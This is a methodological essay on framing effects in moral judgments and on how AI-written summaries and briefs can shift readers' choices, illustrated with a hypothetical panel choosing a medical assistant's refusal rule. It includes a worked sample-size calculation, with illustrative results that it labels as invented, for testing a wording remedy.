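Inconsistency fell by 38% among people who saw equivalent cases side by side and by 23% among people who answered again, one case at a time. The display therefore added about 15 points to the reduction. A researcher who had run only the side-by-side group would have credited the display with the full 38%. The difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small by the usual standards (d = 0.27).

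It is less clear whether the consistency prompt added anything. The average reduction was 10 points larger with the prompt, but the preregistered test didn't find a significant difference (*p* = .069). That test compares ranks, so a few extreme percentages affect it less than they affect an average. If reductions varied about as much in the prompt group as in the side-by-side group, an ordinary comparison of averages would put the prompt's contribution between 2 and 18 points. But people fully resolved about half of their inconsistent pairs with or without the prompt.

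The 23% also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because by the second round people in that group had read both cases of every pair and could compare them from memory. Rereading may have its own effect. In a longitudinal experiment with 607 Americans, Pillai found that repeated encounters with the same report of wrongdoing can affect how people judge it.

Isolating the effect of rereading would require some panelists to read the same wording twice. Half of them would get "answers 900" both times and the other half "refuses 100" both times. If the net shift between these halves was smaller on the second reading, rereading alone would have reduced the effect of the wording.

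Retesting only the people who were inconsistent makes repetition look much more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 panelists read both versions of the refusal-rule brief and the wording affects none of them. Each answer departs from the panelist's preference 10% of the time, so about 180 panelists give two different answers. The developer invites those 180 back and has them read both versions again, without doing anything to help them. Only about 32 are inconsistent this time, so 82% appear to have improved.

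Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Most of the 180 were inconsistent because of a random slip, and most of them didn't slip again when retested. If the developer had also retested the other 820 members, about 148 of them would have become inconsistent, and the total would still have been about 180.

Some of the pairs that became fully consistent in *Fallible but improvable* must have done so by chance, because the percentages in the table's last row cover only pairs that started out inconsistent. Comparing the groups largely removes this problem, since chance should increase consistency about equally in each. The average scores avoid it because they also include pairs that started out consistent. Random variation alone would have left the average for the group that answered separately near 5.11, so its fall to 3.68 needs another explanation.

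Random variation would even have made the average individual reduction negative, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as a reduction of −100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%.

### Reconsidering or matching

Seeing the cases side by side may have led people to reconsider what matters in a case. Or they may have noticed two different ratings on one screen and made them equal without reconsidering anything.

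For a panel, this difference matters because members' answers can match across wordings and still depend on which wording they read first. Suppose half the members read "answers 900" first, and 60% of them choose Rule A. The other half read "refuses 100" first, and 45% choose Rule A. Both halves then see the two wordings together, and every member repeats her first choice under both. Every member is now consistent, but support for Rule A is still 60% in one half and 45% in the other.

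Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi take the more favorable view, arguing that people want to treat like cases alike and that flawed first answers aren't enough to dismiss moral judgments as unreliable. In their study, many inconsistencies remained even after people had openly recognized them. This is evidence against the idea that people only wanted to look consistent, because they could have done so by copying one rating onto the other.

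People who recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but others reduced it without recognizing it. This finding is harder to interpret, because someone who makes her ratings more alike without acknowledging a conflict may have changed her view of the case, or may only have made her answers match.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, examined such revisions more closely, though in financial rather than moral choices. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with the same options presented in several ways. For example, a two-step gamble might reappear as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing or different things. Students could change either choice, both or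 neither.

Roughly half of these screens were placebos, which showed pairs of choices that already agreed. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session, revisions resolved 46.0% of the conflicts, while students changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. So a prompt to reconsider doesn't make people change their answers at random. But the placebos can't rule out that students revised their choices just to look consistent, because students with that motive would also have left the placebos alone.

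The rate of inconsistency across all types fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, but one type didn't shrink. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and the rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. If students had been matching their answers automatically, they should have matched them in these cases too, although there were fewer conflicts of this type to remove.

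The students' final choices also agreed more often across the two sessions, held two to four weeks apart, than their initial choices did (72.2% versus 68.1%). Settling each conflict by coin toss wouldn't have produced that rise. But each option appeared in several versions, and a student who changed her less common answers to match her most common one would have become more consistent without thinking any harder about risk. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the revisions corrected mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible for investments, which have a mathematical structure that students can get wrong, but a moral case may not have such a structure.

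Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) found in two of their studies that people expected their own public good deeds to seem more principled and trustworthy than someone else's. The gap disappeared when people made the two judgments side by side. They may have realized they had no grounds for the difference, or they may not have wanted to look conceited.

### When the cases should differ

Showing cases side by side can also lead people to judge them alike when they have reason to judge them differently. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, used two trolley cases much like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's diversion and trapdoor cases. People who judge such cases separately usually accept diverting the train but reject dropping someone into its path. This pattern fits the doctrine of double effect, under which the drop is wrong because it uses a person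 as a means.

When participants considered the cases together, they tended to abandon that distinction. Some favored acting in both cases because it saves more lives, while others rejected both acts because each one kills somebody. Barak-Corren and Bazerman warn that joint evaluation could polarize moral judgment in this way.

Their explanation is that people who compare cases look for a principle they can easily state and would endorse on reflection. This sounds like reconsideration, but they also mention a study in which a large majority of people couldn't justify judging the two cases differently. People who abandon every distinction they can't put into words will lose some good ones.

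A panel could make the same mistake with two related briefs, one about how strict the medical assistant should be with anonymous users and the other about how strict it should be with hospital staff. Members who read the briefs separately might choose Rule A for anonymous users and Rule B for staff. If they read them side by side, some might see the different answers as a double standard and choose one rule for everyone. That would be a mistake if the assistant can verify who works at the hospital.

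Showing two acts side by side can even reverse how people rank them. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing to be worse when they rated them together. Perhaps the number of lives saved is easier to weigh next to another number, but that doesn't make the side-by-side ranking correct.

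Unlike these studies, which put different cases side by side, the remedy shows two wordings of one case. The refusal-rule brief already presents Rule A and Rule B together, so adding a second description of Rule A gives members no new option to compare. The remedy is therefore unlikely to erase a real distinction, provided the two wordings are equivalent. If they aren't, a member may have a good reason to respond to them differently, and seeing them together could pressure her to ignore it.

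### Tests that could tell them apart

The easiest test uses answers that the panel gives anyway. Each member reads one wording, assigned at random, and chooses, then sees both wordings and chooses again. If members have reconsidered the decision itself, final support for Rule A should be about the same whichever wording they read first. If they have only matched their second choice to their first, the original net shift will remain. Chance differences between the two halves of the panel can obscure the result, so this test needs as large a panel as any other test of net shift.

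The panel could be retested weeks later with new wording and a different pair of rules and numbers. Someone who has settled how much unanswered patients matter to her should apply the same view to the new case. Half the panel could read that one of the new rules "turns away 150 of 1,000 patients with legitimate questions", and the other half that it "helps 850" of them. The net shift should be smaller among members who saw both wordings in the first session than among those who only answered again separately. Repeating the original brief would work less well because people might remember what they chose.

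Benjamin and colleagues came close to this design. The median number of inconsistencies per student fell from six to two during the first session, then rose by the start of the second but stayed below six. Most students saw different amounts of money in the second session, and they too were more consistent than at the start of the first, so memory doesn't explain the lasting improvement. Practice might explain it, because the study had no comparison group that returned without having seen its conflicts. The students may also have learned to expect questions about inconsistent answers.

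One way to test a person's stated reason for changing her choice is to see whether it predicts her answers to a new case. Suppose a member says she switched to Rule B because she had overlooked the patients who get no answer. She should then object to a strict rule in a new case where it turns many patients away, and object less where it turns away very few. Raters who haven't seen her new answers could try to predict them from her stated reason. Her final choice on the first brief will also help predict them, so a second group of raters should see only that choice. If the raters who saw her reason don't predict her answers better than the second group, she may have made the reason up afterward.

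Benjamin and colleagues collected reasons but didn't use them to predict anything. Among the students who revised a choice, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Another 9% considered some of the options equally good, so they may have had little to reconsider.

Students could also answer that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. About 1% gave this answer after revising a conflict, compared with 3% after leaving one unchanged. That isn't what one would expect if students had revised to please the researchers, but Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on it because people may not notice or admit such a motive.

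A developer can test the pressure to please by varying it. One random group would read "we expect most people to choose the same rule under both wordings", and another would read that most people are expected to choose different rules. If the two groups end up equally consistent, the wish to please can't explain much of their consistency. If the hint changes consistency by 20 points, a 15-point gain from side-by-side display is weak evidence that the display itself helps.

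Including some pairs that look equivalent but aren't would also help. One brief might say that Rule A answers 900 of 1,000 legitimate requests, and the other that it refuses 300 of them. Members who are thinking about the facts should often choose differently the second time, while those who are only matching their earlier answer will repeat it. Unlike a placebo that already agrees, such a pair tempts people to be consistent when they shouldn't be. A few members will carelessly miss the difference, so the researcher should ask afterward what the numbers were.

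After a few weeks, the researcher could show each member who changed her mind both her choices, without saying which came first, and ask which she stands by. If members mostly pick the revised choice, they probably accept the change. If they split evenly, many may have been indifferent or have changed an answer only to make the two match. Some will recognize their latest answer and defend it out of pride, which is a reason to ask this question only after the fresh case.

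The tests may give conflicting answers. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve. They looked for specific misconceptions, asked how confident people were, and checked whether the same behavior appeared in a related task where it was objectively a mistake. In experiments on risky choice, the three methods identified different choices and had conflicting implications for which risk preferences are legitimate. A panel's developer should therefore decide in advance which test counts most. The delayed retest seems best, because a panel whose judgments still depend on the wording of its next brief hasn't gained much from becoming consistent on the last one.

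### Checking someone else's answers

All of this assumes that panelists notice their own inconsistencies, which people don't do very well. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, people were more likely to recognize inconsistency in another person's judgments than in their own.

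The second experiment tested three explanations for why people see more inconsistency in others' answers than in their own. People might overlook their own inconsistencies to protect their self-image. If so, making them accountable to others might reduce the gap, but it had no effect. People did spend longer reviewing someone else's answers, but the extra time explained only a small part of the gap. They might also see more inconsistency in others because they have limited insight into others' reasoning. Luptakova and colleagues used low confidence as a sign of limited insight and found no support for this explanation.

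According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see this as a reason to ask other people to scrutinize our moral views. Panelists could exchange their answers anonymously, and each would probably catch more conflicts in a colleague's two choices than in her own. But pointing out a conflict doesn't resolve it, as the unresolved inconsistencies in *Fallible but improvable* show, and a colleague who sees only the answers may object to a distinction that the panelist could have defended. The colleague should therefore ask for the reason behind the two answers before suggesting that they should match.

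## AI-written summaries: what should they be compared with?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the texts by hand in pairs, so every version had an exact counterpart. An AI system asked for a brief produces only one version, and the system may omit information as well as choose the wording. To test whether the brief changes the panel's judgments, a researcher has to decide whether a comparison group should read a brief with the opposite slant, the same evidence without a summary, or the original documents that the summary replaces. Experiments on AI summaries have used all three, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used.

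### With and without a summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summary from those twelve results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The other 396 people saw no summary.

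Everyone then answered questions on six-point scales, including one about a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk. The table shows how far each summary moved people toward its own side, compared with no summary.

| | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (*d* = 0.25) | 0.40 points (*d* = 0.27) |
| Intended behavior | 0.15 points (*d* = 0.09) | 0.35 points (*d* = 0.21) |
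| Policy support | 0.06 points (*d* = 0.04) | 0.34 points (*d* = 0.23) |

(In the paper, the policy effect of harm summaries has a minus sign. The policy statements called for restrictions, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.)

Comparing only the two types of summary would have shown a gap of 0.40 points in policy support, but not how much each type contributed to it. Comparison with the group that had no summary suggests that the harm summaries produced nearly all of the gap.

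That asymmetry could still be chance, because a direct test of whether the two effects differ in size gave *p* = 0.097. The test was imprecise because of how the groups were sized. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

(benefit − control) − (control − harm) = benefit + harm − 2 × control

The control group's average counts twice, so its random error matters most. Yet the control group had only 396 people, compared with about 800 in each group that read a summary. By a rough calculation, putting half of the 2,004 people in the control group and a quarter in each summary group would have made the standard error about a fifth smaller. A study that aims to find out which wording moves the panel should make the control group the largest.

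Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes. The move had no detectable effect on policy support, but the estimate for harm summaries was too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 0.3 points, almost as large as the whole effect of having a harm summary.

Every fact in the summaries was also in the search results, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most, but the page with a summary still repeated one side's arguments. That page also had more to read, yet people spent about as long on it as on the page without a summary, so some probably skimmed the results and took in a less balanced set of facts.

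Harm summaries had a bigger effect on policy support among people who trusted AI more. That might suggest choosing panelists who know how AI systems fail. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who used politically biased models tended to make decisions that matched the bias, even when the bias conflicted with their own party affiliation. Prior knowledge of AI was only weakly associated with a smaller effect.

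### When the summary replaces the original

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries with the original texts. Across product reviews and news interviews, 26% of the summaries changed the sentiment, for example from positive to neutral. The paper also reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review.

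The second figure comes from an experiment with 70 people, according to UC San Diego's article about the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. They were therefore 32 percentage points, or 62%, more likely to say they would buy it after reading a summary.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose between two makers of the same kind of household product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell. Summarizing had made one maker's review more positive but had not changed the tone of the other's. If every choice was between two such products, the 52% for original reviews is close to the 50% expected by chance. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the more positive version.

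Alessa and colleagues report χ² = 78, which, with those percentages, implies about 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. The test treats each choice as if a different person had made it, which overstates the certainty. An effect this large would probably still appear in an analysis that accounted for each person making several choices.

It is much less clear how far the effect applies to AI summaries in general, because the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports that for each of four models, only about 4% of summaries of Amazon reviews made this kind of change. The models more often turned a positive review neutral. The experiment shows that a summary *can* change what people buy, but the average AI summary might reduce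 sales.

A summary can also change the sentiment of its source without distorting it. One reviewer praised a tablet at length, then listed its faults and said she was returning it. GPT-3.5's short summary included the main faults and the return. The language model that classified the texts labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this pair counted as a change. Yet the summary arguably conveyed the reviewer's verdict better than a neutral one would have. Comparing a summary with its source can show that something changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change was for the worse.

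One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether AI summaries distort more than people's do. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use AI at a scale where human summarizers aren't feasible. That is a good answer for Amazon, but a developer who needs one brief about refusal rules could easily ask a person to write it. If the human brief changed the panel's judgments just as much, replacing the AI drafter with a person wouldn't solve the problem.

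### Did the fixes change anyone's choice?

The same study tried 18 methods for making AI output more faithful. They ranged from telling the model to be "an unbiased summarizer" to changing how it picks each word. UC San Diego reports that none worked in every case.

The researchers scored these methods on whether the sentiment changed, how well the summary covered the source and, for news questions, whether the model's answers were accurate. In the purchase experiment, people read either original reviews or summaries whose sentiment had changed. The researchers don't mention a group that read corrected summaries, so the study provides evidence about how to change summaries but not about how to protect people's choices.

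One method made small models considerably more accurate on news questions, but methods for preserving sentiment helped only slightly and could make another problem worse. Alessa and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's summaries changed the sentiment of 14.5% of Amazon reviews without any fix. The best method for this problem made negative words less likely and reduced that figure to 13.6%, or nine fewer reviews in 1,000. But the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

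That method would be a poor choice for the refusal-rule brief, because a model that avoids negative words would tend to write "answers 900" instead of "refuses 100". The brief might score as more neutral on a sentiment classifier while favoring Rule A.

### One hundred rewrites

An AI-written brief may have passed through several systems before anyone reads it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied an extreme case modeled on the telephone game. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. A last step rewrote the text for a human reader.

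One text discussed whether a university should host a controversial speaker. It gave two arguments in favor (free speech and educational value) and two against (safety and the university's reputation). About 200 people read either the original or the final version.

| | Original | After 100 rewrites | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text presented both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 | < .001 |
| Confidence in own position (1–7) | 5.31 | 4.61 | < .01 |
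| Importance of safety (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.43 | < .01 |
| Support for hosting the speaker (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.71 | .50 |

The data in the last row are compatible with the rewriting having no effect on people's policy positions (*p* = .50), but also with a sizable effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.27 points. If half of the readers saw each version, the lower end is more than a third of a standard deviation. That is larger than the effect of harm summaries on policy support in Xu and colleagues' study, which had ten times as many participants. Showing that the rewriting made no important difference would take an equivalence test and probably many more readers.

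Two groups with the same average can also reach opposite decisions. Suppose 60% of one group rate their support at 5 and 40% rate it at 3, while 40% of another group rate it at 6 and 60% rate it at 3. Both groups average 4.2, but the first would vote to host the speaker and the second would vote against it. Since a panel has to vote, the test should record votes.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's own measurements show that the arguments in the two versions differ, although the researchers describe them as identical. They listed eight key points for each argument and counted how many remained after the 100 rewrites. Across this text and a similar one about housing, 25% of the points in the stronger arguments remained, and 14% of those in the weaker ones. Readers who found the final version less fair may simply have noticed that points were missing.

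Weaker arguments lost the most key points when they appeared in the same text as stronger ones. About 38% of the key points about the university's reputation remained when that argument appeared alone, compared with 15% when it appeared with the other three. A brief on refusal rules could lose arguments in the same way. The story of a nurse who couldn't get a dosage in time would probably remain, while a drier point about patients who stop asking questions might not.

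Most of the damage happens early, which matters because no real brief goes through 100 rewrites. In a news article about library renovations, the number of tracked details fell from 26 to about nine, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Hedges and quotations disappeared fastest, typically within one to three steps. If one agent runs a test, another summarizes the results and a third drafts the brief, "may refuse more often in rare cases" could already have become "refuses more often". The instruction to pass on only the important parts makes this kind of loss more likely, and a system told to keep every qualification might do better. People read only the first and last versions, so the study can't show how many steps it takes before readers respond differently.

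We can't rely on panelists to notice such losses. Readers found a cautious text about artificial sweeteners more credible after 100 rewrites than in its original form (4.42 versus 3.78 on a seven-point scale). They correctly answered 42% of factual questions about the library article after the rewriting, down from 81%.

### What changed besides the wording

All three studies changed what people read as well as how it was worded. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did too, and compared each participant's ratings with their own earlier ones. Each of the 278 participants rated four products after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other source. The researchers had changed real Amazon summaries from positive to negative, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow".

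| Study | Comparison | What changed besides wording |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Same page without a summary | One side's arguments appear twice |
| Xu and colleagues | Same summary lower on the page | Nothing but the order |
| Alessa and colleagues | Original review | Length, detail and often the overall verdict |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Original text | Most of the key points |
| Wang and colleagues | The same person's earlier rating | New claims about the product |

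Only the placement comparison meets the standard for equivalent frames. The other comparisons measure what happens when an AI system selects, repeats or alters information, which may be a bigger practical problem than wording. But a reader who responds to missing arguments or a slow autofocus isn't violating frame invariance, and it would be bad for a remedy to make her ignore them.

Comparing people with themselves reduces the effect of differences between people, so a smaller sample is enough. However, one rating can influence the next. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the customer reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

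This suggests that having panel members read the test results before the AI's brief could be an easy remedy. But Wang and colleagues studied garbage bags and dog leashes, and Xu and colleagues couldn't detect an effect of placement on policy support, so the remedy would need its own test on a normative choice.

### Rewording what the AI reads

So far, the researchers have controlled the text that people read. In practice, a developer writes a prompt or a test report, the AI system turns it into a brief, and the panel then chooses. The developer's wording can affect the brief.

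In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a decision changes an AI's advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, legal and career decisions, and stated the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, more often than when the same prompt was repeated.

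Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.6% of cases. In about nine out of ten changes, a model moved from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the odds were stated as a chance of failure. Three raters who didn't know which wording the model had received also found its advice more directive and more focused on risk after the failure wording. This matters for a brief because an AI system that shifts from "uncertain" to "no" might present the evidence against Rule A more forcefully instead of presenting both rules evenly.

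Zhang and colleagues also included a neutral wording, but they gave comparisons with it less weight because it still stated the chance of the good outcome. A panel test would have the same problem, because even a bare table of results needs a column headed "answered" or "refused", and if it has both, one still has to come first.

The raters judged the advice but didn't make any decisions with it. An end-to-end test would cover the whole process:

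1. Write the test results in two equivalent versions, one saying that Rule A "answered 900 of 1,000 legitimate requests" and the other that it "refused 100 of 1,000".
2. Have the AI system write 20 briefs from each version, using the same instructions.
3. Assign every panelist at random to one of the 40 briefs.
4. Compare support for Rule A between people whose brief came from the "answered" version and people whose brief came from the "refused" version.

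The two inputs have to pass the checks for equivalent briefs, but the briefs the system writes from them don't. If the system leaves out an argument because the input used the word "refused", that omission is part of the effect the test should measure.

Writing only one brief from each input would be a mistake, because an AI system can produce quite different briefs from the same prompt. Suppose support for Rule A varies with a standard deviation of 5 points across briefs written from the same input. With one brief per input, chance differences between the briefs would typically produce a gap of about 7 points (5 × √2) between two inputs, however many people read them. With 20 briefs per input, the gap falls to 1.6 points (5 × √(2/20)). People who read the same brief also respond to the same quirks, and the analysis should account for this.

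An end-to-end test can produce a very different result from tests of the AI or the panel alone. Suppose the system writes "answers 900" in 80% of the briefs based on the "answered" input and in 30% of those based on the "refused" input, and writes "refuses 100" in the rest. A test of the AI would show a difference in wording of 50 percentage points. A test of the panel with handwritten briefs might show that the wording shifts support for Rule A by 15 points. If nothing else in the briefs differs, changing the input will shift support by half of that, or 7.5 points. An observed shift of 12 points would suggest that the input also affects something else, such as which arguments the system includes.

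The same design can test a remedy applied before the AI system writes its brief. When Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into a standard form before the model answered, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. A developer could similarly give the system both figures, 900 answered and 100 refused, whichever version the report started with. But the system might still mention only one figure in its brief, and a panel reading "refuses 100" would be no better protected than before. Half of the briefs in each group should therefore come from standardized inputs, so that the researcher can test whether standardizing makes the panel's choice depend less on the wording.

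No published study seems to have tested a remedy on AI-written briefs about a normative choice, though a recent one would be easy to miss. Some 2026 experiments are on similar subjects. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports preregistered studies of how language models influence people's moral inclinations. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to write personalized scenarios about the risks of a policy. The scenarios made the consequences concrete, but some participants thought about a personal predicament instead of the policy.

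Each experiment in *The As-If Machine* compared the tool with one vignette, so a different vignette could have made the tool look better or worse. A panel test that uses only one human-written brief as its baseline would have the same weakness. The test should use briefs by several people, who all work from the same evidence as the AI system.

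## A worked test of a remedy: comparison arms, measures and sample size

A developer who wants to keep the wording of the brief from influencing the refusal-rule panel has no published experiment to copy, so she would have to design her own. Suppose her remedy is to include both figures in each brief. The "answers" brief then says that Rule A "answers 900 of 1,000 legitimate requests and refuses 100", and the "refuses" brief gives the same figures in the opposite order. The test below is an illustration with invented results.

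One coin toss determines which wording a participant reads, and another determines whether the brief includes the remedy. This produces four equal groups, called cells.

| | Chose Rule A, "answers" brief | Chose Rule A, "refuses" brief | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both figures printed | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The remedy effect here is 10 points. An untreated shift of 20 points matches the average that McDonald and colleagues found for moral framing before they corrected for unpublished studies. The correction cut that average by about half, so 20 points is an optimistic starting figure.

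The main result comes from first votes, because a real panel reads one brief once.

### Groups that read a second brief

Two weeks later, everyone who read a brief without the remedy comes back and is again randomly assigned something to read. This allows extra comparisons without new recruits.

| Second brief | Example for someone who first read "answers 900 of 1,000" | What the developer learns |
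|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The same brief | How often people change their vote anyway |
| Neutral paraphrase | "Out of 1,000 legitimate requests, Rule A answers 900" | Whether any rewording unsettles votes |
| Other frame | "Refuses 100 of 1,000" | How many people change, and in which direction |

Suppose 15% of people change their vote on the exact repeat, 16% on the paraphrase and 25% on the other frame. The extra changes then come from switching between "answers" and "refuses". If the paraphrase had also produced 25%, the developer should suspect that any rewording easily changes people's votes, and a remedy aimed at positive and negative wording might miss the problem.

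Distinguishing a 25% flip rate from a 15% repeat baseline takes about 250 people in each group. Many more have to start, because people drop out. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Two sessions are easier to finish than five, but it would be prudent to plan for half the participants to drop out.

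People who read a brief with the remedy should return too. Half would reread the same brief and half would read the other wording, still with the remedy. Without both groups, the developer can't tell whether the remedy changed how people respond to wording or just made their votes steadier in general.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI models. They ran each prompt three times and measured how often runs of the same prompt disagreed. They then compared every run under gain wording with every run under loss wording, which gives nine pairs. Repeating a prompt is a much cleaner test than asking a person twice, because a model can start each run with no memory of the last one.

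### Decisions to make before anyone votes

A developer who sees the results before choosing her analysis can usually find some version in which the remedy works. She should therefore write down the following in advance:

- the full text of every brief
- the main outcome (here, the first vote) and how to count people who abstain
- the scale, since a remedy can look effective in percentage points and useless in odds
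- the number of participants and the date when recruitment ends
- the grounds for excluding someone, which should depend only on what happened before that person read the brief
- the largest remaining net shift she would accept

She can try out drafts beforehand, but only on people who won't take part in the test. Similarly, for their tests of paraphrases and repeated runs, Zhang and colleagues sampled 40 scenarios, used eight to check the method and kept the other 32 for the results.

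The acceptable remaining shift is the hardest item to choose. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists without a theoretical or practical basis for a limit should use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That rule would be too lenient for the panel. With 100 people per cell, Lakens's calculation gives a limit of 0.414 standard deviations. Votes split near one half have a standard deviation of 50 points, so the limit would be about 21 points, and a remedy that left the entire 20-point shift in place would count as acceptable.

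The developer can set a practical limit on the shift she accepts by considering when it would change which rule wins. If she accepts a shift of up to 5 points, the wording can still reverse a majority vote when average support across the two briefs is between 47.5% and 52.5%. She might decide that neither rule has a strong claim to win such a close vote, or she might set a smaller limit and pay for a larger sample.

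### How many people it takes to detect a shift

The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

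When support is near one half, the share choosing Rule A in a cell of *n* people has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*, or 0.25/*n*. The net shift is the difference between two such shares, so their variances add:

standard error of the net shift = √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*) = √(0.5/*n*)

Setting a 20-point shift equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.20)² = 98

The developer therefore needs 98 people per cell, or 196 in all, to detect an effect of wording. Using a more precise value than 2.8 adds about one person per cell. Votes further from an even split vary less, so the calculation slightly overestimates the number needed.

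The remedy effect is the difference between two net shifts, which involves all four cells:

standard error of the remedy effect = √(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*

If the remedy halves the shift, the effect to detect is 10 points:

*n* = (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

That is 784 people per cell and 3,136 in all, sixteen times as many as before. The variance is twice as large because each of the two net shifts adds its own error, and this doubles the number of people needed per cell. The effect is half as large, which multiplies that number by four, and there are twice as many cells.

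| Net shift without the remedy | Total to detect the shift | Total to detect a remedy that eliminates it | Total to detect a remedy that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 15 points | 348 | 1,394 | 5,575 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The last row is the sobering one, since 10 points is close to the corrected average for moral framing.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, also gets a factor of 16, but from a different comparison. In his example, a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another, and researchers want to know both the average effect (20) and the difference between groups (10). The factor drops to 4 if the effects are 30 and 10, and to 1 if they are 40 and 0. For the panel, the shifts are 20 and 10, with an average of 15. Gelman's definition would give a factor of 9, because it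 starts from the 348 people needed to detect the average shift of 15 points rather than the 196 needed to detect the untreated shift of 20 points. It is therefore safer to calculate the sample size for the actual comparison than to assume a factor of 16.

Researchers often underestimate how many participants they need to test whether an effect shrinks. The statistics blog Data Colada gives the example of a famous experiment in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, than while holding it between their lips. The first study had about 31 people per cell. A second study tested whether the effect shrank if people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. It had 21 people per cell but needed at least 62 to have the same power as the first.

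Suppose the developer makes this mistake and adds a remedy while keeping 98 people per cell. If the remedy halves the 20-point shift, she has about a 17% chance of a significant result. Even a significant result would mislead her, because with so few people only a large overestimate of the reduction can be significant. The significant estimates would average about 25 points, which would suggest that the remedy had more than eliminated the shift.

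The test needs a larger sample if some participants overlook the remedy. If only 80% of participants notice the second figure, the average remedy effect falls from 10 points to 8 and the required sample rises from 784 to 1,225 per cell. The developer can ask people for both figures after they vote to see how many noticed, but she should still keep everyone in the analysis.

### Reading both briefs

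Asking each person to vote on both wordings can considerably reduce the sample needed, because each person's two votes are compared with each other. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) illustrates this with data from six sports-card dealers. If we know the price each dealer asked of only one buyer, the three who met a woman seem to have asked $1.67 more on average than the three who met a man. With both prices from all six dealers, the gap is $10. The smaller figure mixed differences between buyers with differences between dealers.

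For the panel, the developer gives each person a score of +1 for choosing Rule A only under "answers", −1 for choosing it only under "refuses" and 0 for voting the same way twice. The average score is the net shift, and its variance per person is

flip rate − (net shift)²

Suppose that without the remedy, 25% of people flip in the direction of the frame and 5% flip against it. With the remedy, these figures are 17% and 7%.

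| | Flip rate | Net shift | Variance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30% | 20 points | 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26 |
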